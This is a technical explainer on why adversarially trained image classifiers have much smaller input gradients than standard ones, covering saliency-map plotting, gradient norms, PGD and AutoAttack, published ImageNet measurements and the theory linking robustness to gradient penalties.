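# Why input gradients are small in adversarially trained image classifiers, and how to plot and compare the resulting saliency maps

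## Saliency maps, input gradients and adversarial training

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly an image classifier's output responds to each pixel of a picture. Researchers use these maps to see which parts of a photograph a neural network relies on, and usually compute them from the network's derivatives. Code that draws a clear map for a classifier trained in the ordinary way (a standard model) can draw a blank one for a classifier that keeps much of its accuracy when someone tampers slightly with the image (a robust model). The map is blank because the robust model's derivatives are tens to hundreds of times smaller and a colour scale fitted to larger values shows them all as one shade, not because the model ignores the picture.

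### From derivatives to a picture

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). From this list, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of one scalar output, such as a logit, with respect to every number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the output changes as the corresponding number increases slightly. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, the gradient has 150,528 entries.

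Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the saliency map with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The input gradient of this score is the list of weights, and an input with a large weight, positive or negative, is important. A deep network has no fixed weight for each input value, but near any given image a linear function approximates its score, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at that image.

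Take a linear classifier that sees three pixels, with the weights for the class "cat" in the second column below.

| Pixel | Gradient (red, green, blue) | Absolute values | Largest of the three | Divided by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, −0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Taking the largest value across the colour channels, as Simonyan and colleagues did, leaves one number per pixel. Dividing by the largest number in the map scales the values to between 0 and 1, and a colour scale then shows 1 as white, 0.5 as mid-grey and 0.125 as close to black.

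These steps are optional, but they matter more than they seem to. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) summed the signed values across channels. In the example, this gives −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so pixels 1 and 2 look equally strong and pixel 3 disappears. Rescaling can also cause problems, because a few pixels in a real image often have far larger gradients than the rest. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a method of averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. It reports that these large values can make a map almost entirely black, and that capping values at the 99th percentile is enough to prevent this.

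Suppose a second classifier has the same weights, each divided by 100, so its largest values per pixel are 0.008, 0.004 and 0.001. Dividing these by their own maximum gives 1, 0.5 and 0.125 again, so the two maps are identical and the difference in size is hidden. Dividing them by 0.8, the first classifier's maximum, gives 0.01, 0.005 and 0.00125. All three pixels then fall among the darkest four of the 256 grey levels on an ordinary screen, which is too dark for the map to be visible.

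### Which output to differentiate

Papers on saliency use "gradient" for the derivatives of different outputs, and the choice of output affects the gradient's size. A logit gradient is the input gradient of zᵢ, the logit of one class i. A loss gradient is the input gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the loss for a classifier is usually the cross-entropy, −log pₜ, where t is the true class. This loss is close to zero when pₜ is close to 1, and it grows without limit as pₜ falls towards 0.

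Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out how the two are related:

∇loss = −(1 − pₜ) ∇zₜ + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over all classes except the true one. So the loss gradient is a weighted sum of logit gradients, and the weights depend on how confident the network is. With two classes, let a small rise in one input value raise the "cat" logit at a rate of 0.8 and lower the "dog" logit at a rate of 0.4, and let the picture show a cat. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss gradient at that value is −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.12. If the probability is 0.999, the same sum gives −0.0012. The logit gradients have not moved at all, yet the loss gradient is a hundred times smaller. The gradient of the probability itself shrinks in much the same way, from 0.108 to 0.0012. On a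 very confident prediction the computer may round the loss gradient to exactly zero.

Simonyan and colleagues used logits. They explained why for a related task, generating an image that maximises the score of a class. A search that maximises the softmax probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes, whereas maximising the logit keeps the search focused on the chosen class. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, differentiated the logarithm of the class probability, which for the true class gives the loss gradient with its sign reversed. Kim and colleagues expected most observations about loss gradients to hold for logit gradients too, since the loss gradient is a linear combination of logit gradients. That is reasonable for the pattern in a map but much less safe for the size of the gradients, as the cat example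 shows, so anyone comparing magnitudes between papers has to check which output each one used.

### Measuring the size of a gradient

A norm is a single number that measures the size of a vector, such as a gradient. For the gradient (2, −3, 6), the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 6.

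Norms also limit how far an attacker may change an image. The linear approximation predicts that the output will change by the sum of each gradient entry times the change in the matching input value. Suppose the gradient is (2, −3, 6) and the attacker may change each value by at most 0.1 (an ℓ∞ limit). The best change is then (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which follows the signs of the gradient and raises the output by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1, or 0.1 times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the best change points along the gradient and raises the output by 0.7, or 0.1 times the ℓ2 norm. With an ℓ1 limit of 0.1, the best change alters only the third value and raises the output by 0.6, or 0.1 times the ℓ∞ norm. In general, the largest predicted increase is the limit times the gradient's dual norm, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ limit, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 limit and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 limit.

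Most work on robust image classifiers uses ℓ∞ limits, so the natural measure of the loss gradient is its ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute derivatives over every value in the image. If all 150,528 derivatives had an absolute value of 0.01, an attacker who could change each value by up to 4/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the loss by about 24 under a linear approximation. For comparison, a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. The actual increase may differ because the loss is not linear, but the example shows how derivatives that look negligible individually can together leave a classifier vulnerable.

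### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration allowed, measured in a stated norm. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) describes an ImageNet classifier whose accuracy falls from 84% to 0% on adversarial examples, although they look the same to a person as the originals.

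Adversarial training makes these alterations part of the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, t) on images x with true classes t as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for

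min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, t) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, which finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most for the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. A fast approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the loss gradient once and shifts every input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, starting from the original image or a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes the loss gradient at the current point, moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that has left the permitted range to the edge. (It is called descent because it descends on the negative of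 the loss.) To test whether the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar losses, which they took as evidence that PGD finds about as bad a perturbation as any method that relies on gradients.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within the budget. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is an upper bound on the true value.

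Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make that limit tighter and comparable between papers. It runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The others are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which only queries the model for its outputs. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but a good score does not prove that a model is robust.

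Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report accuracies for 10,000 ImageNet images, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has a clean accuracy of 76.35% and a robust accuracy of zero, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 63.99% and 34.96%. For Swin-L, a larger and more recent transformer, the standard model has a clean accuracy of 86.13% and a robust accuracy of zero, while the adversarially trained model has 78.53% and 59.56%. In both pairs, the adversarially trained model is more robust but less accurate on clean images.

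### The first pictures of robust models' gradients

The early evidence that robust models have cleaner saliency maps was fairly weak. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) compared several defences on small images of digits and letters. The networks with smooth, readable gradients were mainly those trained with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Adversarially trained networks had gradients that were only slightly more interpretable than those of standard networks, and about as large. This may well be because the adversarial training mixed clean images with one-step FGSM examples, which is a much weaker method than PGD training.

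The contrast became much clearer once researchers used PGD for adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted loss gradients for networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory.

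Zhang and Zhu found the same contrast when they averaged maps over 100 noisy copies of each image. The maps of adversarially trained networks were sparser and kept to the contours of objects. To check whether robust models differ merely because they are less accurate, Zhang and Zhu also tested an under-trained standard network. Its clean accuracy on Caltech-256 was 69.04%, close to the 66.41% of their most strongly trained ℓ∞ model. They repainted the photographs in the style of random paintings, which destroys texture but keeps shape, and tested each network on the repainted versions of photographs it had classified correctly. The robust model got 19.75% of them right, the ordinary standard model 16.83% and the under-trained one 9.75%, so lower accuracy alone does not produce the preference for shape.

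*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that the resemblance between input gradients and natural image structure grew with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined in excessively robust models. Kim and colleagues had already warned that a saliency map can look good without describing the network. For example, two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produce sharp maps by partly reconstructing the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

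These comparisons were about the pattern of the gradients, and the plotting methods removed most information about their size. For the photographs, Tsipras and colleagues clipped the gradients to within three standard deviations of their mean and then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If every derivative in a map is a hundred times smaller, so are the mean and the standard deviation, and the picture is the same (assuming, as the caption suggests, that these statistics were computed separately for each map or each model). Kim and colleagues capped the values at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, which also shrink in proportion to the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also normalised each gradient for display, but they printed its norm in the corner of the picture.

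## Measuring how much smaller the gradients are

In published measurements on ImageNet, the loss gradients of adversarially trained classifiers are on average about 50 to 100 times smaller than those of standard classifiers with the same architecture. For single images, the ratio ranges from about 5 to several hundred. Computing the two models' gradients in different input units can change the ratio by more than adversarial training does.

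### A measuring procedure

A comparison between two models only means something if everything except the models stays the same. In order, the steps are:

1. Fix the scalar to differentiate, for example the cross-entropy loss at the true label or the logit of the true class. Run both networks in evaluation mode, so that other images in the batch cannot affect the result. Software often averages the loss over a batch, which makes every gradient in a batch of 64 images come out 64 times too small. Adding up the losses avoids this.
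2. Fix the images. Both models need the same pictures at the same crop and resolution, and the pictures should be clean ones unless the aim is to study attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even in robust models the gradient norm rises considerably as an image moves towards an adversarial example.
3. Fix the input units. Pixel values may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, or the code may normalise them by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation.
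4. Fix the norm. The ℓ1 norm suits models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but it grows with the number of input values. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture (150,528 against 3,072), so raw ℓ1 norms are not comparable between the two datasets.
5. Compute the norm for each image and only then take the average. Averaging the gradients first lets positive and negative derivatives cancel, which makes the result too small.
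6. Report the distribution as well as the mean. A histogram on a logarithmic scale works well, because the norms can differ by factors of a hundred or more.

### Standard and robust models on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images for three pairs of models. The table gives the mean norms, clean accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column is the standard model's norm divided by the robust model's.

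| Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Mean ℓ1 norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.35% | 0% | 3013 | |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.82 | 53 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.84% | 0% | 3892 | |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.42 | 104 |
| Swin-L | Standard | 86.13% | 0% | 2408 | |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.73 | 71 |

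The norm of 3013 is large because it is a sum over 150,528 input values. Dividing by the number of inputs gives a mean absolute derivative of about 0.02 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.0004 for the robust one. For Swin-B, the corresponding values are 0.026 and 0.00025.

The ratio depends as much on the standard model as on the robust one. The two robust Swin models have similar gradient norms, and Swin-B has the larger ratio mainly because the standard Swin-B's gradients are 1.6 times as large as the standard Swin-L's. Different groups also trained the models in each pair with different recipes, so adversarial training is not the only difference between them.

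In the same paper, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also made a better-matched comparison, in which the adversarial training started from a standard pretrained Swin-B. Over 3,200 images, the mean ℓ2 norm of the gradient was 28.7 for the standard model and 0.31 for the robust one, a ratio of about 93. This is close to the 104 in the table, so differences between training recipes probably do not explain much of the gap between standard and robust models.

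The robust models in the table date from 2020 (ResNet-50) and 2023 (Swin), and newer ones could have a different ratio.

### How input units change the number

The size of a gradient depends on the units of the input. A step of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 is a step of 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the gradient is 255 times smaller on the first scale. ImageNet pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the gradient for normalised inputs is about 0.225 times the gradient on that scale. If the norms in the table above are for pixels from 0 to 1, they convert as follows.

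| Input values | Each derivative is | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | unchanged | 3013 | 56.82 |
| 0 to 255 | 255 times smaller | 11.8 | 0.22 |
| Normalised | 4.4 times smaller | 678 | 12.8 |

The ratio is 53 in every row, so the choice of units doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is the same for both models. If the standard model's gradients are measured on pixels from 0 to 255 and the robust model's on pixels from 0 to 1, the norms are 11.8 and 56.82, and the robust model appears to have the larger gradients.

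This mistake is easy to make with downloaded models, because some libraries build the normalisation into the network and others leave it to the user. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took their standard models from timm and their robust models from RobustBench. If the normalisation had differed between these collections, the ratios would be off by a factor of 4.4. The ratio of 93 in the better-matched comparison makes such a difference unlikely, at least for Swin-B.

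Which row of the units table applies to the published norms is less clear, as the paper does not state their units. It does contain one clue, in a training method that penalises large gradients. The penalty is

(ε/σ) × ‖∇loss‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225

Dividing by σ makes sense if the gradient is taken with respect to normalised inputs, because it converts the gradient to the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The penalty is then the rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts for an attack with budget ε. But this formula describes training, and the measurements in the table may have used a different convention.

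A rough check suggests instead that the published norms refer to pixels from 0 to 1. If they do, the linear approximation predicts that an attack with a budget of 4/255 raises the robust ResNet-50's loss by 56.82 × 4/255, or about 0.9 on average. If they refer to normalised inputs, the norm in pixel units is 253 and the predicted rise is about 4.0. That would be very large for a model that still labels 35% of images correctly under AutoAttack, given that random guessing has a loss of 6.9. This evidence is indirect, so anyone who needs the absolute values should measure them again.

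### Small budgets already shrink the gradient

The robust models in the first table lose 8 to 12 percentage points of clean accuracy, so these results don't show whether a model can have small gradients without losing that much accuracy.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* by varying the budget. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, with five random seeds for each. They kept the weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) the same throughout, so it cannot account for differences between budgets. For ImageNet, they used pretrained ResNet-50 models from Salman and colleagues (2020), the source of the robust ResNet-50 in the first table.

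With small budgets, clean accuracy was comparable to that of standard training, yet the mean ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was already much lower. The results hardly varied between seeds, and the ImageNet models followed the same pattern. Lunk and colleagues show the norms only in charts, so their ratios are hard to compare with the figures above. Still, gradients can shrink without a loss of clean accuracy, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model's saliency map will look blank on a scale made for standard models.

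The shrinkage is not limited to ℓ∞ training either. When Lunk and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks instead, the ℓ1 norm changed as well.

### Differences between images

The mean norm is a poor description of any single image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues print the norms for five example pictures, rounded to whole numbers:

| Image | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard Swin-B | Robust Swin-B |
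|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1912 | 29 | 4511 | 17 |
| 2 | 80 | 14 | 422 | 3 |
| 3 | 148 | 2 | 545 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 13 | 433 | 1 |
| 5 | 373 | 7 | 473 | 2 |

For ResNet-50, the ratio is about 5 for image 4 and about 74 for image 3. For Swin-B, it is above 100 for every image and reaches several hundred, although rounding makes the largest ratios imprecise. Image 1 accounts for about three-quarters of the standard ResNet-50's total, and without it that model's mean would fall from 515 to 166.

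Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report different norms in the corresponding figure of the paper's conference version. There, the standard ResNet-50's norms range from 1312 to 2913 and are 9 to 32 times the robust model's. The individual numbers are therefore best read as an illustration of the spread.

The larger samples show the same spread. In the ℓ2 measurement on 3,200 images, the standard Swin-B had a mean norm of 28.7 with a standard deviation of 93.8. Norms cannot be negative, so a standard deviation three times the mean implies that a small share of images have extremely large gradients. The robust model's norms varied less, with a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

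This affects how many images a measurement needs. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. For the standard Swin-B, it is about 1.7 with 3,200 images (6% of the mean) and about 9.4 with 100 images (a third of the mean). These figures are approximate because the distribution is so skewed, and a median is a useful addition.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the distribution of the robust Swin-B's ℓ1 gradient norms on clean images also has two peaks. The images that the model misclassified were concentrated at the high end.

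The network's confidence may explain this. Other things being equal, the loss gradient is proportional to 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the predicted probability of the true class, so the gradient is 19 times larger when pₜ is 0.05 than when it is 0.95.

Confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the distribution of gradient norms for a second robust model did not have two peaks. Many of the images misclassified by this model, a Swin-B trained on clean images with the gradient penalty described above, had small gradients. The difference may arise because the penalty reduces the gradient norm on every training image, including those the model misclassifies.

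The mean gradient norm is hard to interpret when correctly and incorrectly classified images have very different norms. Suppose a robust model's norm is 10 on every image it classifies correctly and 130 on every image it gets wrong. With a clean accuracy of 77%, the mean is 37.6, which is far from the norm of any image. If the accuracy falls to 64%, the mean rises to 53.2, although the norms within each group haven't changed. A difference in mean norm between two models can therefore partly reflect how often each model is wrong. Reporting the norms separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images removes this effect.

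### Differences within one gradient

The entries of a single gradient also vary enormously in size. Lunk and colleagues plotted a histogram of absolute derivatives for two ResNet-50 models, one standard and one adversarially trained with a budget of only 1/255. They used a subset of the ImageNet validation images and counted each colour channel of each pixel separately. The robust model's values were much more concentrated near zero, but very few were exactly zero.

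When researchers call the saliency maps of robust models sparse, they usually mean that most values are tiny compared with the largest ones. Counting values below a threshold, rather than exact zeros, captures this, but the count depends on the units of the input. For example, a derivative of 0.002 for pixels from 0 to 1 becomes 0.00045 for normalised inputs, which moves it from above a threshold of 0.001 to below it.

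Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 1,000 images to compare the adversarially trained Swin-B with the one trained with a gradient penalty. The adversarially trained model's derivatives had a slightly higher mean, but more of them were extremely small. The gradient-penalty model's values tapered off at around 10⁻⁹, while the adversarially trained model had an extra cluster between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹. Almost all of the difference came from the green channel.

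Nobody knows what causes this asymmetry. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest it may be related to how cameras record green light, but testing this would require the unprocessed camera data for ImageNet. When they doubled the penalty on the green channel in the other training method, clean and robust accuracy both fell by about 0.3 percentage points. They describe the asymmetry as apparently unique to adversarial training, but their comparison did not include a standard model, so standard models may have it too.

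The green values have little effect on an ordinary saliency map, because taking the largest absolute value of the three channels discards the tiny ones. They have more effect on any statistic based on logarithms and on a histogram of all the derivatives, where they can make up a visible part of the left tail.

### Loss gradients and logit gradients

The ImageNet gradient norms in the tables are for the loss, but many saliency maps use the gradient of a logit. The ratio of a standard model's gradient norm to a robust model's may differ between the loss and the logit, because the loss gradient also depends on each model's confidence.

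Image 2 in the table of examples shows how much confidence could affect the comparison. The standard ResNet-50 has a loss-gradient norm of 80 and the robust one 14, a ratio of about 6. Dividing each norm by 1 − pₜ removes the effect of confidence and leaves the norm of the gradient of the true class's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits. If the standard model gave the true class a probability of 0.99 and the robust model 0.7 (the paper does not give the real probabilities), the norms would become 8,000 and about 47, a ratio of about 170. If both models were confidently wrong, 1 − pₜ would be close to 1 for each and the ratio would barely change.

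Anyone who plots logit gradients should therefore measure the logit norms of their own two models rather than assume that the ratio of 50 to 100 applies.

Published measurements of logit gradients are less complete. Lunk and colleagues do not specify which scalar they differentiated to get the gradient norms in their charts. It may well have been a logit, since their theory concerns the network's output before the loss and they computed their saliency maps from logits.

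They did measure the output's gradient explicitly in a much simpler setting, with two-layer networks that classify artificial data with two input values. Some of the networks had standard training, and the others had a close relative of adversarial training that penalises how far the output can move in the wrong direction within the budget. The average ℓ1 norm of the output's gradient was orders of magnitude smaller in the second group. The 1 − pₜ factor cannot have produced this difference, because the measurement doesn't involve the loss. However, only the second group had weight decay, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the adversarial penalty.

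## Why robustness to small perturbations makes gradients small

Where the loss is steep, a small perturbation to the image can raise it a lot. So if no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, its gradient at the image must be small, unless the loss curves sharply nearby. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbations its attack can find, so it acts roughly like a penalty on the size of that gradient.

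### From a limit on the loss to a limit on the gradient

Let g be the loss gradient at an image. To first order, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, because it moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If a model is robust, meaning that no perturbation of size up to ε raises its loss by more than R, then ‖g‖₁ cannot be much larger than R/ε. With ε = 4/255 and R = 1, this limit is about 64, close to the robust ResNet-50's mean norm of 57.

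Robustness to random noise limits the size of the gradient much less than robustness to an attack does. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the dual norm appears only because the attacker matches the change in each input value to the gradient, so that all the contributions add up. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the loss is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. If all 150,528 derivatives for an ImageNet image have the same size, the ℓ1 norm is 388 times the ℓ2 norm. A model can therefore be stable under random noise even if its gradient is hundreds of times too large for it to withstand an attack of the same size.

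### The curvature term

The linear approximation ignores any bending of the loss. To allow for it, let K be a number such that, for every perturbation of size r up to ε, the loss falls short of the linear prediction by at most Kr²/2. The worst perturbation then raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − Kε²/2. Since the rise is at most R,

‖g‖₁ ≤ R/ε + Kε/2

If the loss is convex around the image, it never falls below the linear prediction, so K is zero and the simple limit R/ε holds exactly. If the loss bends down sharply, the second term can be so large that the bound says almost nothing. Take a loss with a single input x, equal to 0.01 × sin(1000x) plus a constant. Its slope at x = 0 is 10, so for ε = 0.1 the linear approximation predicts a rise of 1, but the loss never rises by more than 0.01. Here K is 10,000 and the bound is about 500. (The same argument works for any step shorter than ε,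 and the best choice of step gives √(2RK), or about 14.)

A robust model could thus have steep gradients if its loss were wiggly enough, but adversarially trained networks don't seem to have such a loss. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a standard ResNet-18 on adversarial examples. They measured the curvature of its loss before and after, using the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input) and averaging over 100 random test images. Fine-tuning strongly reduced the curvature on both datasets they tried.

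Their attack results on CIFAR-10 also support this. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original network had an accuracy of 38.0% under one-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and more steps would not lower accuracy further. The fine-tuned network comes close to this, so the first-order argument describes robust networks much better than standard ones.

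### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest loss within the budget. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, replaced this largest loss with its linear approximation, which turns the problem with a maximum inside a minimum into

min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, t) + ε‖∇L‖∗ ]

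where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm of the one that limits the attack. For an ℓ∞ budget, the penalty is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient.

On ImageNet this penalty is severe. A network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a gradient of zero and a loss of 6.9, even in the worst case. Successful adversarial training must achieve an average worst-case loss no higher than this, so the average rise in the loss cannot exceed 6.9 either. For ε = 4/255, this limits the gradient's average ℓ1 norm on the training images to about 440, ignoring the curvature term. The standard ResNet-50's mean norm was 3013, for which the linear approximation predicts a rise of 47 (if the published norms refer to pixels from 0 to 1, as seems likely). Successful adversarial training must therefore produce a much smaller gradient, whatever features the network uses.

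Some versions of adversarial training mix clean and perturbed images in equal parts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, this halves the weight of the penalty to ε/2. They also tested the approximation by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with an explicit penalty on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the gradient, with one-step adversarial examples, or with seven-step PGD examples. The curves of average gradient norm against training strength nearly coincided for these methods.

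A network's vulnerability could also be predicted almost entirely from its average gradient norm, regardless of the method that produced it. The attacks in this test were small (0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255), and a linear approximation works best for small steps. Penalising the ℓ1 norm also lowered the ℓ2 norm, and vice versa, because the two were nearly proportional across networks. This probably explains why Lunk and colleagues saw the ℓ1 norm change even when they trained against ℓ2 attacks.

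The form of the penalty depends on how the attacker is limited. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, considered an attacker who may use a perturbation v of any size but pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ), where δ is now a constant that sets how cheap large perturbations are. Adversarial training against this attacker leads to a penalty on the squared norm,

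L + (λ/2)‖∇L‖∗², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

where C is the largest upward curvature of the loss and δ must be less than 1/C. The expression is an upper bound on the attacker's best result, so minimising it also keeps the adversarial loss down. More curvature means a larger λ, since a curved loss can rise further than its slope suggests. With a hard limit instead of a cost, the norm appears without the square, as in Lyu and colleagues' formula. (Finlay and Oberman print the weight in this case as 1/δ, but their own inequality gives δ.)

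Ordinary training does not push gradients down in this way, and standard networks start out with large gradients. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the typical derivative in a newly initialised network shrinks only as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √d. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which increases √d by a factor of up to 8. The gradient norms still grew in proportion to √d after ordinary training, but strong PGD training eliminated this growth.

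In the same experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images as training went on, but rose on the test images. The penalty acts directly only on the training images, so norms measured on them would make a model look smoother than it is on new images.

### A linear classifier, where the result is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, the effect of an attack needs no approximation. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the margin be y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The input gradient of the margin is w or −w, so its ℓ1 norm is ‖w‖₁ at every image. As Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, write out, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. With the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), the worst-case loss is

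log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x)))

Suppose an input has one strong feature that averages 1 in the direction of the correct class, and 100 weak features that average 0.05 each. Let ε be 0.1. One classifier gives every feature a weight of 1, and another keeps only the strong feature. The table shows the losses for an input whose features all have their average values.

| | All weights 1 | Strong feature only |
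|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 6 | 1 |
| ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient | 101 | 1 |
| Worst-case margin | −4.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss without an attack | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| Loss under the worst attack | 4.12 | 0.34 |

The weak features add 5 to the margin, but an attacker can perturb them to reduce it by 10. The first classifier, which uses these features, therefore has a lower loss than the second only when there is no attack. Dropping the weak features divides the margin by 6 and the gradient norm by 101.

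Training reaches this solution by adjusting each weight separately. In ordinary training, the average push on a weight is proportional to the strength of its feature, which is 0.05 for a weak feature in this example. Chalasani and colleagues showed that if the features are independent given the label, adversarial training subtracts ε from that strength when the weight is positive. With ε = 0.1, the push on a weak feature's weight becomes 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the weight shrinks until it hovers around zero. The strong feature's weight still receives a push of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In general, the weights of features weaker than ε shrink, and do so faster the further ε exceeds the feature's strength.

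Tsipras and colleagues found the same behaviour in linear classifiers trained to distinguish two handwritten digits. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only a few strongly correlated pixels. The researchers also trained standard classifiers on only the most correlated pixels, then gradually added weaker ones. Past a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising but robustness fell.

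### Robust loss and robust decisions

Robustness can mean that the loss stays low under attack or only that the predicted class stays the same. A robust loss limits the loss gradient itself, through the bound R/ε. A robust decision limits the gradient only in relation to the margin. To first order, an attacker can lower the margin m by ε‖∇m‖₁, so the decision is safe when

‖∇m‖₁ / m < 1/ε

In the linear example, 1/ε is 10. The ratio is 101/6, or about 17, for the classifier that uses every feature, and 1 for the classifier that uses only the strong feature.

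For a deep network, Finlay and Oberman add a curvature term to this condition. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the margin can fall below its linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations of size up to ε. No perturbation of that size can change the decision if

(m − ω(ε)) / ‖∇m‖∗ ≥ ε

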